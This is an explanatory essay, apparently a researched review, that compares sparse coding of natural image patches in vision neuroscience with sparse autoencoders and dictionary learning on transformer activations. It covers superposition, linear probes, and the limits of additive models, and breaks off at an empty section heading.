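# Sparse coding of sensory input and dictionary learning on network activations: how they differ

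## The method and the two things it has been applied to

Sparse coding describes data as sums of a few parts, drawn from a large set that a computer has learned from the data. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, two researchers at Cornell University, used it in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* to explain why certain nerve cells in the visual part of the brain respond as they do. Since about 2021 AI researchers have applied nearly the same mathematics to the numbers that pass through a trained neural network while it works, hoping to learn from the parts what the network represents. They usually find the parts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network.

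### The shared equation

Let x be one data point, a list of n numbers. It might hold the brightness of every pixel in a small piece of a photograph. The dictionary D is a set of m vectors d₁, d₂, …, dₘ, which are its elements, and each element is also n numbers long. The code a is a list of m coefficients, one per element. The model is that

x ≈ Da = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

with most of the coefficients at zero. Training looks for the dictionary and the codes that make the following quantity small, on average over all the data:

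‖x − Da‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₘ|)

The first term is the squared error, which is the sum of the squares of the n differences between x and the reconstruction Da. The second term is the sparsity penalty. The researcher chooses the positive number λ, which sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. A count of the non-zero coefficients would be a more direct penalty. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the slope of that count is zero almost everywhere, so it gives no guidance to a training procedure that follows slopes.

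A small example with n = 2 and m = 3 shows what the penalty does. The elements are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. This dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more elements than the data have dimensions, so the data point x = (3, 4) has many exact descriptions. Three of them are 3d₁ + 4d₂, 5d₃ and the half-and-half mixture of these two, 1.5d₁ + 2d₂ + 2.5d₃. The squared error is zero for all of them, but the penalty differs because the coefficients add up to 7 in the first description, 6 in the mixture and 5 in the description that uses d₃ alone.

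With λ = 1 and only d₃ in use, the total loss is (5 − a₃)² + a₃, which is smallest at a₃ = 4.5 rather than 5. The reconstruction is then (2.7, 3.6), a little short of the data. Interpretability researchers call this effect shrinkage.

The learning rule now improves the dictionary, which has been fixed so far, by adding to each element a small multiple of the leftover error, here (0.3, 0.4), in proportion to that element's coefficient. Only d₃ has a non-zero coefficient, so only d₃ changes, and because the leftover error points along d₃, the update only lengthens it. A longer element needs a smaller coefficient, which lowers the penalty without making the code sparser. Every version of the method therefore needs a rule that limits the lengths of the elements.

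### Image patches and simple cells

The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many of its cells are simple cells. Each has a receptive field, the pattern of stimulation to which it responds. Light in one part of a small region raises the cell's firing rate, and light in a neighbouring part lowers it. These parts are usually elongated strips lying side by side, so the cell fires most for a bar or an edge at one place and one angle. Olshausen and Field describe such fields as localized (confined to a small area), oriented (tuned to one angle) and bandpass (selective for structure of about one size).

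Olshausen and Field wanted to know whether these properties follow from the statistics of natural scenes. Earlier attempts to derive them, such as those using principal components analysis, had fallen short. That method finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, using only correlations between pairs of pixels. On 8 × 8 patches of natural scenes, it gave 64 components that were not localized, and the vast majority resembled no known receptive field. Pairwise correlations miss lines and edges, which involve many pixels at once. Olshausen and Field conjectured that each image contains only a few structures from a large set of possible ones, and that searching for sparse codes would find those structures.

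Their data came from ten 512 × 512 pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, which they first filtered. Natural images vary far more in their broad patches of light and dark than in their fine detail, so a squared error on the raw pixels would depend mostly on the broad patches. The first part of the filter, whitening, evens out this imbalance. The second part removes the finest detail, where the square grid of pixels creates artefacts.

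The program then took patches of 16 × 16 pixels and fitted 192 elements to them, starting from random patterns. This is fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch, but the filter had already removed some of the information those pixels could carry. The follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), measures overcompleteness against the effective number of dimensions in the input.

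Training alternated between two steps. For each patch, the program held the dictionary fixed and searched for the best coefficients by conjugate gradient, a standard iterative minimization method, stopping when the objective changed by less than 1%. After every 100 patches, it adjusted the elements by the learning rule above. It controlled each element's length by rescaling it over time so that all coefficients kept the same variance. The dictionary settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

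Overlapping elements compete during the search for coefficients. Olshausen and Field's equation for this step takes the match between each element and the image, then subtracts what the other active elements already account for. In the two-dimensional example, the matches of d₁, d₂ and d₃ with x are 3, 4 and 5. When a₃ reaches 4.5, it reduces the first match by 2.7 and the second by 3.6. The remaining 0.3 and 0.4 are both less than the 0.5 needed to overcome the penalty, so both coefficients stay at zero.

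The main run penalized each coefficient a (after scaling) by log(1 + a²) instead of |a|. Olshausen and Field also tried |a| and a third function, and report qualitatively similar results. They also tested the program on artificial images built from known parts: single pixels, gratings, and Gabor functions (small striped patches that fade out at the edges). It recovered the parts in each case, even the Gabor functions, which overlap.

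On natural scenes, the vast majority of the elements were localized, except for the coarsest ones. They were oriented and selective for different scales, and the full set covered the range of positions, angles and sizes. An element is what the model adds to its reconstruction, while a receptive field is what makes a unit respond, so Olshausen and Field mapped the responses separately by showing the model single spots at every position and recording each coefficient. The resulting fields looked very much like the elements, although competition made the units somewhat more selective. The likeness to V1 is significant because the model was fitted only to photographs, for accuracy and sparseness, without any brain recordings.

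### Transformers and their activations

The second use of the method needs a different kind of data. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both modules add their output to the vector that came in:

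vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In Patel's podcast interview *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, the Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken compared it to a boat on a river that picks up passengers from side streams. An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer for one token, and a researcher can read it from the residual stream or from inside a module.

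A single number in an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one unit of a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. If that is right, it makes sense to fit an overcomplete dictionary with sparse codes to the activations.

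### How the method moved from one field to the other

Dictionary learning was first applied to word vectors, rather than transformers, by several groups between 2015 and 2019. Word vectors are fixed lists of numbers that stand for words regardless of context. One such decomposition splits the vector for "apple" into elements for mobile technology (coefficient 0.22) and fruit (0.16), smaller contributions from elements for organisms and desserts, and a remainder of 0.42 that covers everything else. Olshausen co-authored the 2019 paper in this line of work.

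Two years later he and three colleagues applied the method to a transformer. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), they collected activations from all 12 layers of BERT, an early language model whose activations have 768 dimensions, and fitted a single dictionary to all of them. The procedure is recognizably the one from 1996. They searched for the best code for every activation with FISTA, a fast algorithm for minimizing squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients' absolute values, and then updated the dictionary. They added the constraints that coefficients could not be negative and no element could be longer than 1, and they gave rare words extra weight so that "the" and "a" would not dominate the dictionary.

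One of their elements concerns the word "left". At the input, its coefficient is high for "left" in any sense. By layer 4, the strongest cases all use "left" as a verb, as in leaving a place. Yun and colleagues checked this against a corpus with hand-labelled parts of speech. A simple classifier using only this coefficient distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. This is a strong result for one coefficient, but the test covered only one word. Another element responds to converted units, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". The share of its 200 strongest cases that fit this description rose from zero at layer 6 to 95.5% at layer 10.

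The sparse autoencoder became the usual tool in 2023. It replaces the search for each code by a fixed calculation. An encoder turns the activation x into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used,

a = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Da + b

Here W is a matrix of encoder weights with one row for each latent (each unit of the code), b and c are offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The columns of D are the elements, each of length 1. Training adjusts W, D, b and c together to minimize the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients.

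The encoder weights generally should not equal the elements. If each row of W copied an element in the two-dimensional example, with both offsets at zero, the data point (3, 4) would get the code (3, 4, 5), and the decoder would return (6, 8), twice the right answer. Training has to find weights and offsets that set the unneeded latents to zero. A later variant, TopK, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty term unnecessary. With k = 1, it would keep only the 5 in this example and return exactly (3, 4).

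Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the 512-unit MLP layer of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements. They call the problem "mathematically identical" to classic dictionary learning. They describe the autoencoder as a "weak" algorithm for it, but preferred it partly because it can handle very large datasets. Other researchers of the time did not clearly distinguish the terms. The forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* credits its dictionaries to sparse coding, then explains that simple autoencoders with a sparsity penalty learned them.

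Some researchers have also worked on both applications. Bricken told Patel that he had worked on sparse coding with Olshausen at Berkeley, and that it is "literally what we've been doing since". Olshausen, in turn, co-wrote a paper on language models with Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026). *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* drops the encoder and goes back to a step-by-step search for each code, now on the activations of a modern language model.

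### "The same algorithm"

People often summarize this history by saying that V1 simple cells and sparse autoencoders are the same algorithm. Comparing the three main studies shows where this is right.

| | Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Yun and colleagues, 2021 | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data point | filtered image patch, 256 pixels | BERT activation, 768 numbers | MLP activation, 512 numbers |
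| Reconstruction | weighted sum of elements | weighted sum of elements | weighted sum of elements, plus an offset |
| Cost | squared error + sparsity penalty | squared error + sparsity penalty | squared error + sparsity penalty |
| Coefficients | positive or negative | never negative | never negative |
| Source of the code | separate search for each patch | separate search for each activation | one pass through a trained encoder |

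The equation supports the substantial overlap shown in the second and third rows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also places the overlap at this level, describing the "same basic mathematical template" with activations in place of images.

The shared equation defines which dictionaries and codes count as good, but it is not an algorithm, which would be a procedure for finding them. The 1996 program had no encoder, and *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines sparse coding and sparse autoencoders as two techniques. The data and the search procedure changed at different times. Yun and colleagues kept the search procedure but applied it to network activations, and the autoencoder papers then changed the procedure.

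The comparison with simple cells is even looser, because Olshausen and Field's experiment tested the shape of receptive fields but not how cells acquire it. They do remark that a network with only local connections could carry out their equations, which makes a biological version conceivable.

The equation does not support the claim, made in some versions of the slogan, that the method recovers the dictionary the brain or the transformer was already using. In 1996 x was a piece of a photograph, so the fit used no data from inside a brain. In a sparse autoencoder x does come from inside the network, but a low loss shows only that x has a short description. The network may or may not compute with the terms of that description.

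## What the dictionary is taken to describe

A short description of x is informative only if its terms stand for something. Vision researchers and interpretability researchers interpret the same equation differently, and they differ most on which part of it represents the neurons.

### Images as sums of causes

The theory of simple cells combines four statements:

1. A natural scene contains only a few causes at a time, out of very many possible ones, and these occur roughly independently of each other. An edge at a particular place and angle is the standard example.
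2. Each cause adds its own pattern of light, so an image patch is a weighted sum of such patterns.
3. A dictionary fitted to enough patches will have those patterns as its elements.
4. Each simple cell signals one coefficient, so its firing rate shows how much of its element the current image contains.

The sparsity penalty builds in the assumption that causes are few and independent. It has a separate term for each coefficient, so it doesn't account for which causes tend to occur together.

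Only the statement about simple cells concerns the brain. Barez and colleagues trace the idea behind it, that brains represent information with sparse signals, to Barlow (1961) and Field (1994). Olshausen and Field (1997) describe sparse coding as a strategy for making the cells' own output sparse. But a coefficient in their model can be negative and a firing rate cannot, so representing one coefficient would take two cells with opposite preferences.

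### Activations as sums of features

Interpretability researchers start from a claim about the network. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model, and based the work on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents meaningful concepts, called features, as directions in its activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that there are more of these directions than the space has dimensions, and that they are almost perpendicular.

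The case for a sparse autoencoder also assumes that only a few features are present on any one token, and that a sparse dictionary fitted to many activations will find the network's directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats each activation as a sparse sum of unknown "network features". The dictionary succeeds if every network feature is close to some dictionary element. On this view, a correct dictionary is a property of the network and exists before anyone fits one.

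### Where the neurons stand

| | Sparse coding of images | Sparse autoencoder on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Data point x | image patch | state of one layer for one token |
| One entry of x | brightness of one pixel | value of one network unit |
| One element | pattern of light | direction in activation space |
| One coefficient | firing of one simple cell | strength of one feature |

In the sparse coding theory of vision, neurons correspond to the code, whereas in interpretability the activations of a network's neurons are the data that the researcher wants to decompose.

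The small example with x = (3, 4) and the code (0, 0, 4.5) shows the difference. In vision, 3 and 4 are the brightnesses of two pixels, and the code describes three cells, two silent and one active. In interpretability, 3 and 4 are the outputs of two units inside a transformer, and 4.5 exists only in the sparse autoencoder, as an estimate of how strongly some feature is present.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, use three quantities that make the reversal easy to write down. Latent variables z represent what is in the world, such as an elephant. A process g turns them into data g(z), such as a photograph. A brain or an artificial network f then turns the data into neural activity f(g(z)). In the vision theory, the sparse sum describes the data, g(z) ≈ Dz, and the brain undoes the mixing, so that f(g(z)) ≈ z. Under the superposition hypothesis,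 the sparse sum describes the activity, f(g(z)) ≈ Dz, so the latent variables are still mixed in the neural activity and the researcher has to separate them.

The word "superposition" can hide this difference. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) says that superposition "in visual data", under a different name, is one of the founding observations of computational neuroscience. That is correct, but in the vision theory the mixture is the image, and the cells separate it.

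The two theories therefore make opposite predictions about single neurons. If simple cells signal coefficients, each should respond to one kind of pattern and stay silent most of the time, whereas a typical network unit should respond to several unrelated things if units hold a mixture. Bricken and colleagues found such a unit, which responded to both academic citations and Korean text.

Brain areas also seem to differ from one another in this way. Neuroscientists have long argued over whether single cells or whole populations carry the meaningful variables. Klindt and colleagues note that population codes are common in areas that control movement but seem less frequent in visual areas. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task variables from the population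 after excluding the individually selective cells. Such an area resembles the interpretability picture more than the V1 picture.

### Dictionaries fitted to brain recordings

A closer biological counterpart of a sparse autoencoder would take recorded neural activity as x. If V1 works as Olshausen and Field propose, that activity should need little unmixing, and most dictionary elements should each consist of roughly one cell.

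Some researchers have fitted dictionaries to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. *Fast and Scalable Distributed Deep Convolutional Autoencoder for fMRI Big Data Analytics* (2017) includes one such analysis, with a dictionary of 400 elements. Each element is a time course of one brain network's activity, and its coefficients form a map of where in the brain that time course appears. A data point is the signal from one place over the whole scan, whereas in a sparse autoencoder it is the state of all the units at one moment. Sparsity in the fMRI analysis therefore means using few time courses to describe each place, rather than few features to describe each moment. Because each fMRI measurement pools the activity of a great many cells, this method cannot show whether a single cell carries a mixture.

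*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a TopK sparse autoencoder to the activations of POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The dictionary describes these activations rather than the recordings that POYO+ takes as input. The features it finds are therefore features of a model of the cortex, and may or may not exist in the cortex itself.

Klindt and colleagues also mention a more direct comparison from their earlier work, in which they formed weighted combinations of units in image-recognition networks and in datasets of neural responses to images. On average, the combinations captured coherent features better than individual units did. This suggests that recorded visual cells may themselves partly mix features, although the combinations were not an overcomplete sparse dictionary.

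### Two reasons for an overcomplete dictionary

In vision, extra elements give smoother coverage, because edges vary continuously in position and angle while a dictionary has a fixed number of elements. Suppose the data points are arrows of length 1 at any angle in a plane, and each code may use only one coefficient, positive or negative. With two perpendicular elements, an arrow halfway between them loses half its squared length, since cos² 45° = 0.5. Four evenly spaced elements capture at least 85% of the squared length of any arrow, and eight capture at least 96%. The arrows don't fall into four or eight groups, so the number of elements only sets how finely the dictionary covers the angles.

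Olshausen and Field argue that because overlapping elements in an overcomplete dictionary compete, a unit's response is not a purely linear function of the image. They suggest this may explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists observe in simple cells.

Interpretability researchers want extra dictionary elements because they expect a layer to have more features than dimensions. A layer may have a few thousand dimensions, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, argue that producing text requires so many concepts that a model would have to store more features than it has dimensions. In principle, then, the dictionary should have as many elements as there are features.

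Overlap between elements also has different causes in the two cases. Neighbouring elements in an image dictionary overlap because they describe similar edges. In superposition, unrelated features overlap because the space has too few dimensions for them all to be perpendicular, and each interferes with reading the others. However, Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, notes that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can also lie in similar directions, so that each helps a reader detect the other.

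### What counts as superposition

An older definition of superposition, which Klindt and colleagues take from Smolensky (1990), requires only that the representation of two things together be the sum of their separate representations. They tested this on a vision transformer, a network that turns images into vectors. They added its vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with its vector for a picture of both. In ten further examples, such sums matched better than a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵). The same test on raw pixels found no effect (p ≈ 0.88). The evidence is modest because the sample is small and two separate objects are an easy case; addition fails for some other combinations.

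Klindt and colleagues also rely on a theorem to explain why activations should be sums. Under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a network that reaches the best possible loss on a classification task represents the latent variables up to a linear map. But the theorem assumes as many latent variables as dimensions, and superposition requires more latent variables than dimensions, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem therefore does not cover cases that need an overcomplete dictionary.

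Interpretability researchers now usually mean something stronger than addition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt a definition with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

- the direction of every feature in the set has a non-zero inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and
- a single decoder recovers the value of every feature in the set, leaving at most a chosen fraction ε of its variance unexplained.

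The claim that a network holds more features than dimensions requires, in addition, that the recoverable features outnumber the dimensions.

This definition explains why a unit with several meanings is weak evidence of superposition. If two features lie on perpendicular directions, each aligned with one unit, rotating both directions by 45° makes each unit respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and nothing is in superposition. Shi and colleagues also describe small models that had ample room for every feature, but in which random starting weights still left several features on the same unit.

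The original evidence for superposition comes from toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022. They trained each network to compress artificial lists of feature values into fewer dimensions with a linear map, then reconstruct the lists using the map's transpose followed by a ReLU. When the features were sparse, the trained networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. Features f₁ and f₂ each independently equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only the number h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). This is correct unless both features are on, when h = 0 and the decoder reads both as 0. At p = 0.05, that happens on 0.25% of inputs. The expected squared error is 2p² = 0.005, compared with p = 0.05 for a network that stores f₁ alone and always reads f₂ as 0, so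 sharing the dimension cuts the error to a tenth. The decoder must be nonlinear to achieve this, because a linear decoder can explain at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

These models show that training can produce superposition when features are sparse. But the experimenters chose the features and trained the networks to reconstruct them. A language model is trained to predict text, and nobody knows its features in advance.

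### Storing a feature linearly and reading it linearly

The hypothesis that features add up as directions concerns only how they are stored. Garg and colleagues call this property linear representation and distinguish it from linear accessibility, which means that one fixed linear map can read the features back. A feature is linearly accessible if the inner product of the activation with some fixed vector b, called a probe, is always within ε of the feature's value.

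Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). They overlap, but the probe (1, −0.75) recovers "cat" exactly, because its inner product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (0.6, 0.8). If a third feature has the direction (0, 1), the probe also picks up −0.75 times that feature. No other "cat" probe can avoid interference from both other features, because no nonzero vector in the plane is perpendicular to both of their directions. Some interference is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions, so the remaining question is how many dimensions are needed to keep it small.

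*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many dimensions are needed to recover a million concepts when 100 are active at once. A nonlinear method that searches for a sparse code needs about 920, while a linear probe needs about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096, so on this estimate the nonlinear method could recover its concepts even though linear probes could not.

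Both figures come from formulas for how the number of dimensions grows. With m features, k of them active, the formulas are

nonlinear recovery: k ln(m/k) = 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920

linear recovery: (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k) = (10,000/4.6) × 9.2 ≈ 20,000

The underlying theorems do not specify the constant factor in each formula, and these numbers assume both factors are 1. The nonlinear formula comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It assumes that the activation is exactly a sum of at most k directions, that the directions are suitably spread out, as random ones usually are, and that whoever decodes the activation already knows them. Anyone fitting a dictionary to a language model has to learn the directions first.

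The linear formula has stricter requirements. Garg and colleagues require one linear map to read every feature to within ε for every combination of k active features, with values anywhere between −1 and 1. Their proof of the lower bound also assumes that ε is larger than k^1.5 × √5/√m, which is about 2.24 for 100 active features out of a million. Guessing zero for every feature is never wrong by more than 1, so even that would meet an error limit of 2.24. The figure of 20,000 therefore comes from applying the formula outside the range in which Garg and colleagues proved it.

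They are mainly interested in cases where k is of the order of log m, which is about 14 for a million features. With k = 14, the same two formulas give about 160 and 830 dimensions, so 4,096 is enough for both. How serious the gap is depends heavily on how many features are active at once, which nobody has settled for real models.

Demanding success on every combination may also be too strict. Vompa requires only that a linear reader succeed with high probability on a given combination when the directions are random. The sufficient number of dimensions then grows in proportion to k instead of nearly k². Without noise, it is 2k ln(2m/δ)/ε², where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For k = 100 active features out of m = 1,000,000, an error ε of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 15,300, still far more than 920. Fewer dimensions may be enough, so the result does not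 show that 4,096 is too few, but it does show how much the constant factors matter.

The numbers are also relevant to how many features the network itself can use. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activation and applies a simple nonlinearity. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and such a nonlinearity to a linear readout does not greatly increase the number of features it can recover in the worst case. If the network must read a feature in a single step, something like the linear limit applies to it too. Vompa points to a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding over several layers, which would let them pack features more densely. The proof does not establish whether training produces such a procedure.

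### Structure of the text or structure of the network

Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a latent that is active on French text. The latent might describe something the network built. But since the text was already French before the network processed it, the dictionary might instead have recovered a regularity of the text that almost any conversion into vectors would preserve.

This second possibility is consistent with the mathematics. Compressed sensing works especially well when the directions are random, and random directions require no learning. Before training, a language model typically assigns a random vector to each token in its vocabulary. With 30,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, roughly the sizes in BERT, these vectors overlap only slightly, and exactly one token is present at each position. A good dictionary fitted to those vectors would have one element per token. The untrained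 network would then have 30,000 features in superposition, by the definition that Shi and colleagues use.

Sparse dictionaries can be readable without any network. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues computed word vectors from counts of which words occur together, then fitted a sparse, non-negative dictionary to them. In a test of interpretability, precision was 92% for the sparse dictionary and 46% for a standard factorization without sparsity. In the experiments reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, automated interpretability scores failed to separate trained transformers from random ones.

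This would not be an objection to the vision theory, whose dictionary is supposed to describe the structure of the input. The achievement of 1996 was to recover that structure from photographs alone. In interpretability, whether it is an objection depends on what the researcher wants to recover. Klindt and colleagues want to recover the latent variables of the world, so finding structure that was already in the input counts as success. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* aims to recover the network's own features, which may differ from those variables. Hu and colleagues warn that a model can use representations unlike the ones that generated its training data.

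The sample of text also limits which network features a dictionary can find. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together in the sample, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The dictionary might therefore show one feature where the network uses two separate variables.

The experiment on the word "left" by Yun and colleagues suggests that the network made a property of the text readable along one direction, but did not create that property. Whether "left" is a verb depends on the sentence, so it is a feature of the text alone in the sense that Garg and colleagues use, and exists whether or not any model reads the text. The dictionary element did not single out the verb at the input, but did by layer 4. The text was the same at both points, so the change must come from the computation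 in between.

Even that does not establish that later layers use the direction. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode some linguistic properties that their training task did not require. A network can therefore itself produce a direction that has no effect on its output, and only intervening on the activation could reveal this.

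## Where the assumption that parts add up fails

A dictionary can fit data well even when the real parts do not combine by addition, because extra elements can fit what a sum of those parts would miss. A low reconstruction error therefore does not show that the parts add up.

### Overlap, shading and movement in images

When a shop window shows both the goods behind the glass and a reflection of the street, the light from the two adds at each pixel, so a weighted sum describes the picture correctly. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions*, give sound waveforms as another case where addition holds.

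Most surfaces, however, are opaque, so where two overlap, a pixel has the brightness of the one in front. If their brightnesses are 0.8 and 0.3, the pixel's brightness is 0.8 or 0.3, never the sum, 1.1. An additive dictionary can still reproduce the picture exactly by using a third element that subtracts the hidden surface from the overlap, but the code then has three parts for a scene that has two. The filter that Olshausen and Field applied to their photographs doesn't change this, because it is linear and so the filtered version of a sum is the sum of the filtered versions.

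The brightness of a matt surface is roughly the share of light it reflects times the light that falls on it, so shading multiplies rather than adds. For example, a wall might be painted in two colours that reflect 0.9 and 0.3 of the light, with a shadow across its lower half that cuts the light from 1 to 0.5. The paint edge is then a step of 0.6 in the lit half (0.9 against 0.3) and 0.3 in the shadow (0.45 against 0.15). Adding one element for the paint edge to one for the shadow edge would give the same step in both halves. Taking logarithms of the brightness would turn this product into a sum, but it would not make occlusion additive.

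The additive model works better when the shadow covers the whole patch, because halving the light roughly halves every coefficient. But the coefficients then rise and fall together, which conflicts with the assumption that they are independent. Bornschein and colleagues reduced this effect by rescaling their filtered patches to a fixed range before fitting.

The assumption also fails for movement, because shifting or rotating a part adds nothing to the scene. If a bright spot moves from one pixel to the next, a code that gradually lowers one pixel's coefficient and raises the other's passes through two half-bright spots, rather than one spot halfway between. Image dictionaries do better because their elements are wide and overlap. *The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) arranges these elements by horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and scale. Several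 neighbouring elements usually represent one real edge together. In one of the paper's illustrations, eight non-zero coefficients represent only three parts.

The number of active elements is thus a poor estimate of the number of parts in an image, and a small movement between two video frames can change the code greatly. Chen and colleagues keep the additive model but add a linear map that pools its coefficients. They train the map on video so that smooth movement in the image follows a nearly straight path in the pooled values. This handles movement but does not solve the occlusion problem.

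### Replacing the sum with a maximum

Bornschein and colleagues compared two models that differ only in how they combine elements. In both, each element is either present or absent in a patch, and both learn the noise level and the typical number of active elements from the data. At each pixel, the additive model sums the values of the active elements, while the maximum model takes the value with the largest magnitude. If two active elements have the values 6 and −2 at some pixel, the additive model predicts 4 and the maximum model predicts 6.

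They trained both on the same filtered patches of natural photographs, along with a standard sparse coding model whose coefficients could take any value. All three learned many striped, edge-like elements of the kind Olshausen and Field had found. The maximum model also learned a much larger share of globular elements, which are round spots with a surround of opposite sign and no preferred angle. It used four to five elements per patch on average, while its additive counterpart used seven to eight.

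Bornschein and colleagues explain the globular elements by considering two striped elements that cross at right angles, which add up to something close to a round spot. If the coefficients can take any value, the model can scale the sum to the right brightness without a separate round element. If each element must be fully present or absent, the sum is too bright, so learning somewhat favors round elements. With the maximum rule, crossing stripes never produce a round spot, so the dictionary has to contain a round element.

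Physiologists have found many globular receptive fields in macaques, ferrets and mice. The share in these recordings is well above what the additive models predict and somewhat below what the maximum model predicts. The difference between the two models remained after several changes to the filtering and when both had the same fixed sparsity. But this evidence for occlusion is not decisive, because two other studies obtained many globular elements from additive models by setting the sparsity manually. Bornschein and colleagues reply that those settings were probably not the best ones for the data.

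Their example patches also show why reconstruction error is a poor way to judge the combination rule. Across four patches, the normalized error was 0.08 to 0.12 for standard sparse coding, 0.37 to 0.47 for the additive model with present-or-absent elements, and 0.42 to 0.63 for the maximum model. Much of the gap arises because only the standard model can scale its coefficients. Despite its higher error, the maximum model usually selected elements that corresponded to visible edges and corners, while standard sparse coding used many elements that were only loosely related to them.

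The maximum only approximates occlusion, because it ignores depth. With raw brightness values, it would return 0.8 even where the surface of brightness 0.3 is in front. An explicit occlusion rule avoids this by deciding what is visible at each position. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses such a rule to recognize partly hidden objects. At each position, either the object model or an occluder model accounts for the data, never their sum. The positions belong to the feature map of an image-recognition network, and the model's parts are object templates and generic occluder patterns rather than small edges. Bornschein and colleagues expect explicit occlusion to matter more at this level of objects and their parts than for V1. The Python library *ProSper* (2019) supports sparse coding with non-standard priors and combination rules.

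### The sums built into a transformer

The assumption that parts add up seems better justified in a transformer, because the residual stream is a running sum. In a 12-layer model, the final vector is the sum of 25 terms: the input vector, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

There are only 25 of these terms, and all are present on every token, so they are not the features that a sparse autoencoder looks for. Each term can also depend on its input in a complicated way. For example, an MLP might write some direction w only when a text is both in French and about cooking. Its output is added to the running sum like any other, but w is not the contribution of "French" plus the contribution of "cooking". The architecture guarantees that module outputs add, but not that the effects of the text's properties add inside a module.

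An MLP's output is also, by construction, a sum of fixed vectors, one per hidden unit, each weighted by that unit's value. But these units are what interpretability researchers found hard to understand in the first place. Bricken and colleagues fitted their dictionaries to activations inside an MLP, after a nonlinearity, so the argument from the residual stream does not apply to those dictionaries.

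Normalization adds a complication. In most current language models, each module reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream. A common version divides the vector by its root mean square:

normalized x = x / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)/n)

Suppose feature A contributes (2, 0) and feature B contributes (0, 2), and their sum is divided by its root mean square before the module receives it. If only A is present, the root mean square is √2 and the module receives (1.41, 0). If both are present, the root mean square is 2 and the module receives (1, 1). Adding B reduces A's contribution to the module's input from 1.41 to 1, although A's original contribution is still (2, 0).

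This is closer to a change of lighting than to occlusion, because the division shrinks every coefficient by the same factor and the normalized vector is still a sum of the same directions. A sparse autoencoder can fit it as well as before, but a researcher can no longer tell from a coefficient how strongly the next module receives that feature. In BERT, which Yun and colleagues studied, normalization follows each addition and rescales the running sum itself, so even treating that sum as the total of the module outputs is correct only if those rescalings are taken into account.

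### Features that need two dimensions

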